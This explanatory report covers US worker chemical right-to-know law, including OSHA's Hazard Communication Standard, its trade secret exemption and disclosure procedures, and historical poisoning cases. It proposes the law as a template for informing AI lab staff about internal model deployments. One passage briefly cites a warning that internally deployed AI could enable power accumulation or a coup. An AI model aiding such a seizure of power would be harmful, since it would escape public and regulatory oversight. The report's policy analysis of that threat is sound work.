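# Worker chemical right-to-know laws and their trade secret exemptions as a template for AI labs

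## What are worker right-to-know laws, and why compare AI labs with chemical plants?

Worker right-to-know laws require employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals they handle. The main one in the United States is the Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued in November 1983. Under the standard, a company that makes or imports a chemical must work out what harm it can do, label the container, and write a safety data sheet, a standard document on the chemical's ingredients, hazards and precautions. Employers who buy the chemical must train their workers and let them see the sheet. Several states and cities have passed their own laws, some before the federal rule.

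The federal rule also protects trade secrets. A trade secret is information that a business keeps confidential and that gives it an advantage because competitors do not know it. A company may withhold an ingredient's identity as a trade secret, but it must still disclose how the ingredient can harm people.

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise a similar question. The public doesn't see some of what their models do. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models in-house, including models it never releases. Model instructions are the written rules and system prompts (text a model receives before it starts work) that set out how a model should behave and whom it should obey. An engineer could help train a model without learning who in the company uses it, for what purpose, or under which instructions.

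Workers in chemical plants and AI labs can do little about the dangers of what they are working on if they do not know what it is. A worker who cannot tell what is in a drum does not know which gloves to wear or whether to refuse the job. H2O's *Employee rights to information under the OSHAct*, a short legal text, says that workers plainly lack knowledge of the risks and that job applicants have no legal right to it. It disputes an assumption economists sometimes make, that dangerous jobs pay more because workers know the risks and bargain over them. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the 1983 rule, accepted the government's finding that poor communication is itself a hazard, because people who handle a toxic substance are more likely to come to harm if they do not know what it contains.

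### Why employers kept quiet

Employers had commercial reasons to tell workers little about hazards, and some said so publicly. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* (Derickson, 2025), an openly pro-union history, quotes the 1972 hearings on OSHA's asbestos rule. A spokesman for the asbestos industry testified that a label mentioning asbestosis and cancer "would surely spell the demise of a number of major product lines". A flooring manufacturer worried about morale and "excessive demands" from the workforce. The warnings prescribed in the final rule used neither "danger" nor "cancer".

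None of that had much to do with trade secrets in the strict sense, but claiming secrecy was a convenient way to refuse awkward requests. In 1966 Frank Burke, the safety director of the United Steelworkers union, asked a Pennsylvania state hygienist for the results of dust monitoring at a Bethlehem Steel plant. According to *Fighting Toxic Ignorance*, the hygienist referred Burke to the company, citing the need to protect possible trade secrets, but didn't suggest that this case involved any.

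Employers often did not know what chemicals their workers were handling. In the early 1970s the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace health, surveyed hazards across American industry. Nearly three quarters of the exposures it found involved products sold under trade names, and for 90% of those products neither the workers nor their employers knew the chemical composition. An AI lab, by contrast, trained the model and wrote its instructions, so someone at the lab knows what went into it. The difference in knowledge is more between colleagues than between a supplier and a customer.

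### Two outbreaks

Two episodes from 1977 and 1978 show what workers were missing, and a difference between them matters for the design of any right-to-know law.

The first began in the autumn of 1977 at a Maryland factory that made polyurethane foam. Men on the evening shift found that they had trouble urinating. Several went to doctors, who did not take seriously the idea that the job was to blame. By February the workers had run their own informal survey and found similar symptoms in 22 of the 40 people on the shift. They suspected a catalyst they knew by its trade name, NIAX catalyst ESN, which the plant had begun using in large quantities some months earlier. Keogh, Pestronk and colleagues (1980), in *An Epidemic of Urinary Retention Caused by Dimethylaminopropionitrile*, describe what followed. The manufacturer supplied a list of ingredients, which showed that the catalyst was 95% dimethylaminopropionitrile.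 Another foam plant, in Massachusetts, was found to have used the same catalyst and had a similar outbreak. Of the 141 Maryland workers the doctors examined, 85 reported urinary retention, compared with 6 of 75 at a sister plant that used little of the catalyst. The company stopped using it in late March 1978, and no new cases appeared.

A full ingredient list on day one might not have prevented this. Industry had used the chemical under another trade name for more than a decade without anyone recognising its effect on the bladder, so even an honest data sheet might not have mentioned it. But the chemical's name would at least have given doctors something to look up, which could have shortened the search for the cause. The worst-affected man had told his doctors for six months that the trouble came from work, and they had ignored him.

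The second, better-known case began in the summer of 1977, when workers at Occidental Chemical's plant in Lathrop, California, began talking over lunch about their difficulty having children. The plant handled DBCP (dibromochloropropane), a pesticide that kills worms in the soil. Their union asked seven men to give sperm samples, and NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978) records that all seven results were abnormal. A physician, Donald Whorton, then retested five of the men and examined 36 more employees. Eleven men had sperm counts of one million per millilitre or less, and they had worked in the pesticide area for three years on average. Another eleven had counts above 40 million, which many doctors would call normal, and most had worked there only a few months.

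Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA at the time, and her co-author Monforton later wrote in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* that Shell and Dow, which sold DBCP, both had data by 1958 showing testicular damage in rats. At 5 parts per million in the air the rats' testes shrank, and at 20 parts per million every male was sterile. Shell's consultant recommended keeping workplace air below 1 part per million and using impermeable clothing where skin contact was likely, but a Shell representative called this advice impractical. The approved label told users not to breathe the vapours and to work in a well-ventilated place, but did not mention testicular damage.

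Industry toxicologists had published their animal results in a journal in 1961, but nobody had a duty to pass the finding on to the people filling the containers at Lathrop. The case is often described as one of concealment, and the label supports that reading, but anyone with access to the journal could have read the results. The recommended exposure limit would not have protected the workers either, since the air measurements at Lathrop in 1977 were below half of it (absorption through the skin may have added to the dose). The men found the problem by comparing their experiences, which is a fairly strong argument for giving workers information even where managers believe they are following expert advice.

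OSHA issued an emergency limit that September and a permanent limit of one part per billion the following March, a thousandth of the old recommendation. Twelve of the men were still sterile four years later, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Good Neighbor Policy*. Most of the workers settled their claims out of court, and five who went to trial won $4.9 million, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

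The foam workers didn't know the name of the chemical they were handling, whereas the pesticide workers lacked information about the hazard. A law that covers only the name or only the hazard would leave one of these problems unsolved. Trade secret claims mostly concern the chemical's name.

### Thirteen years to a federal rule

Unions had claimed a right to know since at least 1950, when Burke told a conference of government hygienists that state inspectors were giving their reports on dangerous plants only to management. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required OSHA's standards to prescribe labels or other warnings so that employees learn of "all hazards to which they are exposed". But OSHA did not issue a rule to carry out that requirement until 1983.

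NIOSH recommended a federal right-to-know rule in 1974. In June 1975 an OSHA advisory committee proposed labels, disclosure of chemical data and training, but its four union members dissented, partly because the labels would not have to list components by chemical name. OSHA then made little progress. A House subcommittee held critical hearings in 1976, and the next year the full committee accused OSHA of "miserly use of its delegated powers". OSHA asked for public comments in January 1977 and received 81, generally in favour.

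In *Hazard Communication* (1983), the published text of its final rule, OSHA attributed the delay to the difficulty of defining hazards and choosing how to communicate them. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* blames business resistance. Both explanations could be true, but the asbestos hearings make it hard to believe that the difficulty was purely technical.

On 16 January 1981, in the last week of Jimmy Carter's presidency, OSHA finally published a proposal, which the Reagan administration withdrew on 12 February. Also that January, Philadelphia passed the first city ordinance in the country to give both workers and the general public a right to information about toxic chemicals. The Public Interest Law Center, which drafted the ordinance, recalls broad opposition from business and a negotiated compromise. More than forty organisations had campaigned for it, including unions, environmental groups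 and neighbourhood associations. At a council hearing the previous October, an autoworkers' activist had opened the valve on a gas canister labelled only "X17". Council members scattered, demanding to know what they were breathing. It was compressed air, and the committee voted for the bill. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*, the law required employers using any of 450 substances to label the containers and file data sheets with local agencies, which had to show them to anyone who asked.

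Other places copied it. Cincinnati passed an ordinance in 1982, and by August 1983 ten states had statutes. New Jersey passed its broad Act the same year. The Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know* puts the eventual total at about 18 states and 30 localities. The laws all differed, which was a serious nuisance for chemical companies selling nationwide. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* says an administration devoted to deregulation wrote a new federal regulation because a single national rule could preempt, or legally displace, the state and local ones. The Third Circuit also thought that the wish to spare companies a patchwork of state laws had played at least some part.

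OSHA published its new proposal in March 1982, adding an exemption for trade secrets, and held nineteen days of hearings in four cities. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, Shell and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed the principle of telling workers about hazards. OSHA published the final rule on 25 November 1983, and it covered only manufacturing.

OSHA had few statistics to support its 1983 rule. It cited NIOSH's estimate that about 25 million Americans, one worker in four, might be exposed to at least one known hazard, but conceded that the survey was ten years old and that nobody had good figures on how much workers were not being told. It said the rule rested mainly on the experience and policy advice of the people who testified. Advocates of comparable rules for AI labs will probably be asked for numbers, and could fairly reply that OSHA adopted its rule without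 good ones.

### Staff as a check on AI labs

This history is relevant now because some people hope that AI lab staff can restrain their employers. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff hold unusual power over their employers because so few people can do the work. Staff have pushed back against military contracts and, at one company, forced the return of a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave together. The commentary calls them society's first and last line of defence, but acknowledges that their power is limited because executives control the budgets and other people will replace those who resign.

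Employees are most important as a check on a lab when outsiders can't see what it is doing. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, warns that highly advanced systems deployed internally could become serious threats long before regulators or the public know they exist. The dangers it describes include an uncontrolled accumulation of power, up to an AI-enabled coup. If a lab's leaders used a model this way, employees might be the only people in a position to notice. The Brookings commentary seems too quick to assume that they would notice because they are closest to the technology. Someone can work closely on a training run and know nothing about a deployment two floors up. The foam workers were similarly uninformed, though they handled the catalyst every night.

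The parallel with chemicals is imperfect because the Hazard Communication Standard protects workers themselves, whereas an AI lab's staff would mostly learn of dangers to other people. Philadelphia's ordinance, which gives the public access to information, is a little closer. A limited search found no proposal to model the rights of AI staff on chemical right-to-know law, so the application to AI labs is this report's own analysis.

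So far, AI employees have mainly asked for a right to warn. *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, in The Financial Gazette, reports that a group of OpenAI employees published a letter in 2024 asking companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after exhausting internal routes. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law centres on illegal acts, while many AI risks break no law yet. Later advocacy has taken the same position. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting reports of dangers to public safety, whatever form the danger takes.

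A right to warn protects people who already know something, so it depends on a right to know, which gives them the information. At the start of that summer, the men at Lathrop had little to warn anyone about beyond a suspicion shared over lunch, and even the best whistleblower statute would not have given them Shell's findings from rats. A right to know also depends on a right to warn, because an employee who learns of a dangerous use and cannot safely mention it is not much of a check on anyone. The chemical campaigners faced a similar problem, and once they had the 1983 rule, they began organising for a right to act on the information it gave them.

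## What must employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals?

Under the Hazard Communication Standard, information goes down the supply chain along with the chemical. OSHA last revised the standard in May 2024. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2025) reprints the opening of that revision, where OSHA said it was not changing the basic structure. ILPI's *The OSHA Hazard Communication Standard (HCS)*, a private company's online copy, gives the text now in force.

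A manufacturer might ship a drum of acetone, a common solvent, to a car body shop, where workers use it to clean metal before painting.

### The maker classifies the chemical

The manufacturer has to classify the acetone by gathering the available scientific evidence on how it can hurt people and comparing that evidence with criteria in two appendices to the standard, one on health hazards and the other on physical hazards such as fire. For example, a liquid belongs in Category 2 for flammability, the second most dangerous of four grades, if its vapour can catch fire below 23°C and it boils above 35°C. Acetone goes in Category 2 because its vapour can catch fire at about −20°C and it boils at 56°C. It is also classified separately for irritating the eyes and for giving off vapour that can make people drowsy.

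OSHA does not approve the manufacturer's classification. OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026), its manual for inspectors, states that the agency neither classifies chemicals nor takes responsibility for other people's classifications, though its specialists can help an inspector review one. The body shop has to classify the acetone itself only if it chooses not to rely on the manufacturer's classification.

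This puts the job on the manufacturer, which has the formula and usually some test data. A small body shop has neither. In *Auchter*, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that OSHA should instead have adopted an official list, NIOSH's registry of toxic substances. The Third Circuit sided with OSHA, which had found that no single list could stay up to date and that this one included merely "potential" hazards. The registry's editor had noted that it covered substances present in nearly every household.

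The standard's weak point is that manufacturers have no duty to test their chemicals. They must consider existing evidence, but if nobody has studied a chemical's effect on the bladder, as with the foam catalyst in Maryland, they have nothing to report. The standard does require whoever prepares a data sheet to mark any heading where they found no relevant information, so readers can at least tell a gap in the evidence from a finding of no harm. A similar rule for AI labs would have the same weakness, and a lab that had to disclose only known dangers would have some reason not to look for others.

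### The label, and who chooses the words

When the drum leaves the factory, its label must carry six elements.

| Element | On a drum of acetone |
|---|---|
| Product identifier | "Acetone", matching the name on the data sheet |
| Signal word | "Danger" ("Warning" is for less severe hazards) |
| Hazard statements | Highly flammable liquid and vapour; causes serious eye irritation; may cause drowsiness or dizziness |
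| Pictograms | A flame and an exclamation mark |
| Precautionary statements | For example, keep away from heat, sparks and open flames |
| Responsible party | A company's name, US address and US telephone number |

Once the manufacturer has classified the acetone, another appendix determines the signal word, the pictograms and the text of the statements.

OSHA's 1983 rule asked for "appropriate hazard warnings" and left the wording to companies. OSHA introduced standard signal words, pictograms and statements only in 2012, when it aligned the rule with the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. The delay is surprising, given the asbestos industry's fight to keep mention of cancer off its labels. A company that writes its own warning can be accurate and still tell the reader very little. Standard wording also helps workers who have learned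 to read one label understand others.

Fixed criteria go out of date. The UN revises its scheme every two years. OSHA's 2024 text mostly follows the seventh revision, from 2017, although the ninth came out in 2021. According to the OSHA manual, a company that follows a newer revision risks breaking the American rule if the two conflict.

### Hazards that appear only in use

Some products become more dangerous when people use them. The manual gives the example of a hair-smoothing product that reacted to form formaldehyde when salon stylists used it as intended, so the manufacturer had to warn salons about it. Similarly, a petrol producer must warn buyers about carbon monoxide from engines.

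The 2024 revision wrote this principle into the duty to classify. Manufacturers must now include hazards from a change in a chemical's physical form, and hazards from reaction products "associated with known or reasonably anticipated uses or applications". IHMM, which certifies managers of hazardous materials, gives the example of a solid that turns into combustible dust when someone cuts or grinds it. Oregon OSHA's side-by-side comparison, *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024), shows no such language in the old version of the paragraph. Even so, the change in practice may be smaller than it looks. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*, considers the new wording consistent with OSHA's longstanding guidance to manufacturers.

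OSHA's first draft went further. Trade groups objected that suppliers would have to understand every customer's processes, which they called "extremely challenging, if not impossible", according to the trade publication Chemical Watch. OSHA answered that it meant only uses a manufacturer knows of or can reasonably anticipate. It explained in its *Hazard Communication Collection of Information Related Comments* that it had reworded the duty partly to separate the hazards of a chemical as shipped from the hazards of using it later. The duty also stops after one step, so a company that sells methyl methacrylate to a plastics maker need not warn about products made from the finished plastic.

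Suppliers were still unhappy a year later, when lubricant makers and other trade groups complained in ILMA's *Industry Coaliton Letter Hazard Communication Standard* (2025) that a commodity chemical can have thousands of plausible uses, and that some customers refuse to disclose theirs because the information is commercially confidential. The objection seems fair. Although the manufacturer knows the substance best, customers know more about how they use it, and nothing in the standard obliges them to report back.

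Much of what staff at an AI lab would want to know is how its models are used. A lab that deploys a model internally is both supplier and customer, so it could hardly claim that the customer won't disclose the use. That claim would be more convincing for a model the lab sells to thousands of outside businesses.

OSHA staff members Carter and Kim explained in *US OSHA HazCom Updates* that hazards from chemical reactions during use must appear in Section 2 of the data sheet but do not have to appear on the label. Someone who reads only the label can therefore miss them.

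### The safety data sheet

A supplier that sells acetone to a body shop must provide the safety data sheet with or before the first shipment. The sheet has sixteen sections in a fixed order, which does not quite match the order in which a worker would need them.

| What a worker wants to know | Sections |
|---|---|
| What is this, and who supplies it? | 1 Identification; 3 Composition and ingredients |
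| What can it do to me? | 2 Hazards; 11 Toxicological information |
| How do I work with it safely? | 7 Handling and storage; 8 Exposure controls and personal protection; 9 Physical and chemical properties; 10 Stability and reactivity |
| What do I do if something goes wrong? | 4 First aid; 5 Fire-fighting; 6 Accidental release |
| What happens to it outside the workplace? | 12 Ecological information; 13 Disposal; 14 Transport; 15 Regulatory information |
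| Is this sheet current? | 16 Other information, including the date of the last revision |

For someone wiping down a car door with acetone, Section 8 of the safety data sheet is probably the most useful. It covers ventilation and gloves, and the type of glove matters because acetone gets through thin nitrile within minutes, while butyl rubber holds up well. In Section 3, a company may withhold an ingredient's identity as a trade secret under certain conditions. OSHA does not enforce the content of Sections 12 to 15 because they fall outside its jurisdiction.

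Whoever prepares the sheet must add significant new information about a hazard, or how to protect against it, within three months of learning of it. The deadline for revising the label is six months. The 2024 revision relaxed the existing six-month rule only for containers that a company has already packed and labelled for sale. The company may leave the old label on those containers if it sends a new label for each one with the shipment.

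If these deadlines had existed in 1958, Shell and Dow would have had three months to report on DBCP's data sheet that the chemical had shrunk the testes of their rats. DBCP was a pesticide, so the Environmental Protection Agency would control its label today, but OSHA can still require data sheets and training for workers who manufacture pesticides.

### What happens inside the workplace

The body shop that receives the drum must have a written hazard communication programme describing how it will handle labels, data sheets and training. The programme must list every hazardous chemical known to be on the premises, under the names used on the data sheets. It must also explain how the shop will warn workers about the hazards of unusual jobs, such as cleaning out a tank, and about chemicals in unlabelled pipes. If a contractor's staff work on site, the shop must give their employer access to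 the data sheets too.

Employers must also make sure that containers filled in the workplace are labelled. If a worker pours acetone from a drum into a squeeze bottle, the bottle needs a label with at least the product's name and general information about its hazards. The label isn't required if the same worker will use up the bottle or keep control of it during that shift, but it is required once the bottle goes back on a shelf for the next person.

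Employers must keep the data sheets "readily accessible during each work shift" to workers in their work areas. They may store the sheets on a computer as long as nothing prevents immediate access. A binder in a manager's locked office would not meet the requirement. Workers don't have to give a reason for reading the sheets or tell anyone they have done so.

Employers must train workers when they start the job and again whenever a new kind of hazard enters the work area. The training must cover how to detect a leak (by smell or with a monitor, for instance), what the chemicals can do, how workers can protect themselves, and how to read the labels and safety data sheets. Employers can teach by type of hazard instead of covering every product. Workers may not absorb everything, but employers must tell them about dangers they would not have known to ask about.

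Employers' duty to inform workers without waiting for a request is perhaps the most important feature for AI labs to copy. An engineer who has never heard of an internal deployment cannot file a request about it, so a right that depended on asking would mostly help people who already had suspicions.

The standard also limits which workers must be informed. It covers those who may be exposed to hazardous chemicals in normal operations or a foreseeable emergency, but not office staff who encounter them only in isolated instances. The body shop's bookkeeper, for example, has no right to training on acetone. This limit makes sense when the danger is to the workers' own health. At an AI lab, where the main danger may be to outsiders, it would exclude many of the people who could usefully object.

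### The deadlines now in force

Companies are still moving to the 2024 version of the standard. The first deadline was 19 January 2026, but four days before it, OSHA postponed every date by four months. In *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026), the notice announcing the delay, OSHA admitted that it had not finished guidance that companies had asked for. It skipped the usual public comment period because the deadline was so close. The classification guidance appeared that January, according to *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching* (Bergeson, 2026). The new inspection manual took effect on 19 May, the day of the postponed deadline.

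Manufacturers, importers and distributors had until that day to comply for single substances such as acetone. Employers had until 20 November 2026 to update their workplace labels, written programmes and training where necessary. For mixtures, such as most paints, the dates are 19 November 2027 for suppliers and 19 May 2028 for employers. Until the relevant date, a company may follow the 2012 version, the 2024 version or both.

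Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 4 million current American data sheets by SDS Manager, a company in the data sheet business. Suppliers had not revised 50.7% of the sheets since the new rule took effect. In workplaces' own files, only about one sheet in five was a post-rule version. An old sheet isn't necessarily wrong, particularly for mixtures, whose deadline is a year away, but a worker looking at a binder can't easily tell which sheets are out of date.

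### Laboratories and other workplaces

Laboratories have lighter duties. They must leave the labels on incoming containers, keep the accompanying data sheets within reach during every shift, and train their staff. They don't need a written programme or a list of chemicals, and they must produce their own labels and data sheets only for chemicals they ship out. Many research laboratories must also follow a separate OSHA standard written for them.

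The exemption suits places that handle small amounts of many substances, but it would be a poor template for AI. A rule that required full documentation only when a product was released outside the company would not cover internal deployment.

Most other workplaces come under the full standard because of *Auchter*. The 1983 rule covered only manufacturing, which OSHA justified on the grounds that manufacturing had 32% of total employment but more than half of the reported illnesses from chemicals. The Third Circuit accepted these figures but disagreed that they justified limiting the rule to manufacturing. Under that rule, a spray painter in a factory would get data sheets and training, but one using the same paint on a building site would get neither. The rule also left out hospital workers, who could encounter more toxic substances than a typical factory worker did.

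OSHA argued that it was free to set priorities and that container labels would alert workers in other industries. The judges agreed that the agency could regulate one industry before another. But once it had issued a standard, it had to explain why applying it to other workers with similar exposures would not be feasible, which it had not done. The judges also found labels insufficient because the law called for workers to learn of all the hazards they faced. The court left the rule in force for manufacturing and ordered OSHA to extend it to other sectors unless it could show that this was infeasible. OSHA expanded the standard to all industries in August 1987.

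### Exposure and medical records

Data sheets describe a product in general, so they don't record how much acetone vapour was in the air of a particular body shop on a given day. A separate OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1910.1020, gives workers access to exposure and medical records. Exposure records include air measurements and the results of tests for chemicals in workers' bodies. Employers must normally provide access within fifteen working days of a request or explain the delay. They must keep exposure records for at least thirty years, since some diseases take decades to appear. A recognised union can see exposure records without each worker's permission, but it needs a worker's written consent to see that person's medical file.

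This rule requires employers to share records only on request, and only those they have on file, so an employer that never measured the air has no measurements to provide. The Third Circuit called it a much lighter burden than the Hazard Communication Standard, because it only gives access to records that employers keep anyway.

AI labs keep similar records, such as logs of how staff use a model and results of safety tests. Letting employees see them would take less new paperwork than writing a data sheet for every use, but employees would first have to know what to ask for. In 1966, the state hygienist sent Frank Burke to Bethlehem Steel for its dust measurements, so he knew what to ask for. Under the present rule, the company would have to let his union see any such measurements it held.

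## When may a company keep a chemical's identity secret, and who can still obtain it?

The body shop's acetone is sold under its chemical name, so its identity is not a secret. The primer on the next shelf is a mixture, and the company that blends it may have spent years finding an ingredient that makes it harden faster than other primers. If the data sheet names that ingredient, a competitor can copy the product. Paragraph (i) of the Hazard Communication Standard lets the company leave the name off the sheet under certain conditions, but it also gives some people a way to get the name.

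### What a company may leave off the sheet

Under the current text, which ILPI reprints, a company may withhold two things from Section 3 of the data sheet: an ingredient's specific chemical identity and its exact percentage in the mixture, or the exact range if the amount varies between batches. The specific chemical identity is the chemical name or any other identifier that reveals exactly what the substance is.

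The company must be able to support its claim that the information is a trade secret, and it must still disclose the ingredient's properties and effects. It must state on the sheet that it is withholding information as a trade secret. If it withholds the percentage, it must give an approximate range. It must also give the withheld information to health professionals, workers and designated representatives who meet the conditions for access. A designated representative is a person or organisation that a worker has authorised in writing to use the worker's rights. A recognised union qualifies automatically.

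The exemption is tolerable because companies must still disclose a chemical's effects. A safety data sheet may leave out the name of a paint hardener, but if the hardener can cause asthma, the sheet must warn painters and describe the right respirator. Under OSHA's inspection manual, the sheet must also show any official exposure limit for the secret ingredient. A good chemist could sometimes guess the substance from its limit, so OSHA seems to have accepted some risk to the secret.

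According to the manual, a company that withholds information must mark the omission on the sheet with the words "trade secret", and "proprietary" is not enough. A company that hides an ingredient's registry number, which chemists use to identify a substance, must supply another identifier and explain where it comes from. The manual's example is "Company XYZ Product Number: 12345". A doctor who calls the company can then at least specify which ingredient they are asking about.

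The replacement name can be almost meaningless. OSHA's *Attachment A*, a set of excerpts from the agency's explanation of its 2024 revision, confirms that a generic name is not required, so a company could list propanol as "Component 1" rather than "alcohol". Some commenters wanted OSHA to copy Australia, where a company can keep the identity of a moderately hazardous chemical secret but must give its generic name. OSHA answered that it had not proposed this and would need a separate rulemaking to consider it. That looks like a missed opportunity, since a generic name like "alcohol" gives workers useful information while revealing little to competitors.

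Under the federal rule, a company can claim a trade secret without anyone's approval, whereas New Jersey set up a system for filing claims with the state. A federal claim usually goes untested until someone asks for the chemical's name and the company refuses. One anonymous commenter told OSHA they had seen companies use poorly supported claims as a pretext for hiding hazardous ingredients. OSHA replied that enforcement was the best remedy for misuse. Its inspectors can demand the secret information during a visit, but a body shop may go years without an inspection.

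Paragraph (i) never requires a company to disclose trade secrets about its process, such as the temperature at which it blends the primer or the order in which it adds the ingredients. This protection used to be wider. The 1983 rule never required a company to reveal its precise formula, and the 1994 text, as OSHA published it, still protected percentages as well as processes. Today a requester who meets the conditions can get the exact percentages, and Oregon OSHA's comparison shows that this was already true before the 2024 revision. Someone who has the names and percentages of all the hazardous ingredients has a good part of the recipe, but not the process or the harmless ingredients, which no data sheet has to list.

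### Percentages in bands

Before the 2024 revision, a company that claimed an ingredient's percentage as a trade secret could leave it out. Now it must report one of thirteen bands, which OSHA took from Canada's rules: 0.1–1%, 0.5–1.5%, 1–5%, 3–7%, 5–10%, 7–13%, 10–30%, 15–40%, 30–60%, 45–70%, 60–80%, 65–85% and 80–100%. The bands overlap, and the company must choose the narrowest that fits.

Suppose the primer is 12% hardener. Both 7–13% and 10–30% contain that figure, but 7–13% is narrower, so that is what the sheet shows.

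If the amount varies between batches from 4% to 9%, no single band covers the whole range. Between 0.1% and 30%, the rule lets a company join two neighbouring bands, so it can report 3–10% by joining 3–7% and 5–10%, the only pair that covers every batch.

| True amount | Single bands that contain it | What the sheet may show |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7–13% and 10–30% | 7–13% |
| 4–9% | None | 3–10%, from 3–7% and 5–10% |
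| 0.9–2% (OSHA's own example) | None | 0.5–5%, from 0.5–1.5% and 1–5% |
| 50–75% | None | The true range |

The last row reflects a rule that companies may not combine bands above 30%, because OSHA thought the combined bands would be too wide to tell workers much. A company whose range fits no single band above 30% must therefore print the real figures, though it may still hide the chemical's name. A company may also report a narrower range than the bands require, such as 3–9% in the second case. A narrower range can help the company because it must classify the product by the worst hazard anywhere in the range it reports. There is no band below 0.1%, so if such a small amount helps to make the product a health hazard, the company must give the actual concentration on the sheet.

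Trade groups told OSHA that the concentration bands would reveal too much. The American Chemistry Council gave the example of a solution with one component at 95% and others at 2% and 3%. It argued that a competitor who read "1–5%" on the sheet might need only a few tests to work out the recipe. The argument is plausible, but companies selling in Canada had used the same bands on and off since 1988, and OSHA noted that nobody had produced a real case in which the bands had exposed a secret. On the other side, NIOSH had found a data sheet that listed an ingredient at between 0.5% and 50%. Some worker safety groups still objected that bands would leave people less certain about their exposure. Bands do tell workers less than exact figures, but they tell them more than a sheet that omits the concentration.

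The change will take a while to reach the body shop, because concentration bands matter mainly for mixtures, and suppliers of mixtures may still leave concentrations blank until the November 2027 deadline.

### What counts as a trade secret

All of this depends on a company having a trade secret in the first place. The standard borrows its definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, published in 1939. Under that definition, the business must be using the information, which need only give it a chance of an advantage over competitors. An appendix to the standard, which ILPI reproduces as *Definition of "Trade Secret" (Mandatory)*, reprints the commentary on that definition. The commentary concedes that an exact definition is impossible and lists six factors to weigh instead:

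- how far people outside the business know the information
- how far employees and others involved in the business know it
- what the company does to guard it
- how valuable it is to the company and its competitors
- how much effort or money the company spent developing it
- how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it.

OSHA explained in the Federal Register (1985), the government's official journal, how it would apply these factors. An employer cannot credibly claim that a widely known ingredient is a trade secret. Nor can a company claim an ingredient it has patented, because the patent has already made it public. The claim is stronger if it would take extensive analysis to work out what is in a complex mixture. OSHA's *Criteria for trade secret status* (2001), a letter to a Michigan company, confirms that publicly known ingredients do not qualify.

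The commentary also excludes information about "single or ephemeral events", such as the terms of a secret bid, the salaries of certain employees or the launch date of a new model. A trade secret must be something the business uses continuously, such as a formula, a machine or a customer list, but it doesn't have to be novel.

Two of the factors give a company a reason to restrict what its own employees know, because doing so strengthens its claim. The Federal Register notice says that OSHA would expect to find such restrictions inside the plant. The commentary allows a company to tell employees who work with the secret, or anyone else who promises to keep it, without losing protection. But an employer worried about its legal position will probably tell fewer people than it safely could, and an AI lab would have the same reason for caution.

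### Emergencies

A company must immediately disclose a secret chemical's identity or percentage in a product when a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that the information is necessary for treatment. The company cannot insist on paperwork first, but it may ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement as soon as circumstances permit. Older versions of the rule gave this power to physicians and nurses, and the 2024 revision extended it to other licensed health care professionals acting within their licence.

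The company may not dispute the clinician's judgement that the case is an emergency. Under OSHA's manual, the local director is to telephone the manufacturer as soon as such a referral arrives and ask it to give the information directly to the clinician. If the manufacturer still refuses, OSHA can issue an administrative subpoena. If that fails, OSHA must go to a federal court at once. OSHA will also cite the manufacturer for a willful violation, which carries the highest fines, if it can prove one.

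This would not have helped the foam workers in Maryland much, since their sceptical doctors would hardly have declared an emergency.

### Written requests

The foam workers would have done better with a written request. Workers can now make one themselves, as can their designated representatives and health professionals who provide services to exposed workers, including toxicologists and industrial hygienists (specialists in measuring and controlling workplace hazards).

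The request must describe, in reasonable detail, at least one of seven occupational health needs: assessing a chemical's hazards, sampling the air, monitoring workers' health, treating workers, choosing protective equipment, designing controls such as ventilation, or studying the effects of exposure. The list covers a broad range of health purposes, but it excludes journalism and a union's use of the name as leverage in a pay dispute.

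The rule also requires the requester to explain in detail why the name or percentage is essential and why four other kinds of information would not be enough: the chemical's properties and effects, ways of controlling exposure, ways of measuring exposure, and ways of diagnosing and treating harm. This is probably the hardest part to write, since the requester has to argue that a fact they do not know is important. A foam worker could have written that many people on the shift had similar symptoms, that nothing on the sheet explained them, and that a doctor needed the chemical's name to search the medical literature.

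Finally, the requester must describe how they will keep the information confidential and sign an agreement to do so. If a union or an individual worker hires a toxicologist, both the toxicologist and the client must sign. The agreement can limit use of the information to the health need in the request. It can also include a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance what the signer will owe for a breach. The sum must be a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and the company may not require the requester to post a penalty bond as security before seeing the information. These limits prevent an employer from deterring requests by setting an excessive sum, but a reasonable estimate of the loss from a leaked formula could still be far more than a painter earns. The company also keeps any other remedies the law allows.

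A worker who obtains a chemical's name in this way can't share it with a colleague unless the agreement or the company allows it. They may disclose it to OSHA, but must tell the company beforehand or at the same time, so they can't secretly include the name in a tip. They could still complain to OSHA without giving the name, since OSHA can demand it from the company directly.

### Refusals

A company that refuses a request for a chemical's identity must do so in writing within thirty days. The refusal must include evidence that the identity is a trade secret, give specific reasons, and explain in detail how other information could meet the health need.

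The requester can then send the request and the refusal to OSHA. If the company ignored the request, OSHA's manual advises the requester to document that instead. The director of the local office reviews the papers with help from the department's lawyers and may ask either side for more information. The director must decide whether the company has supported its claim of secrecy, whether the requester has shown a health need, and whether the requester can keep the information confidential.

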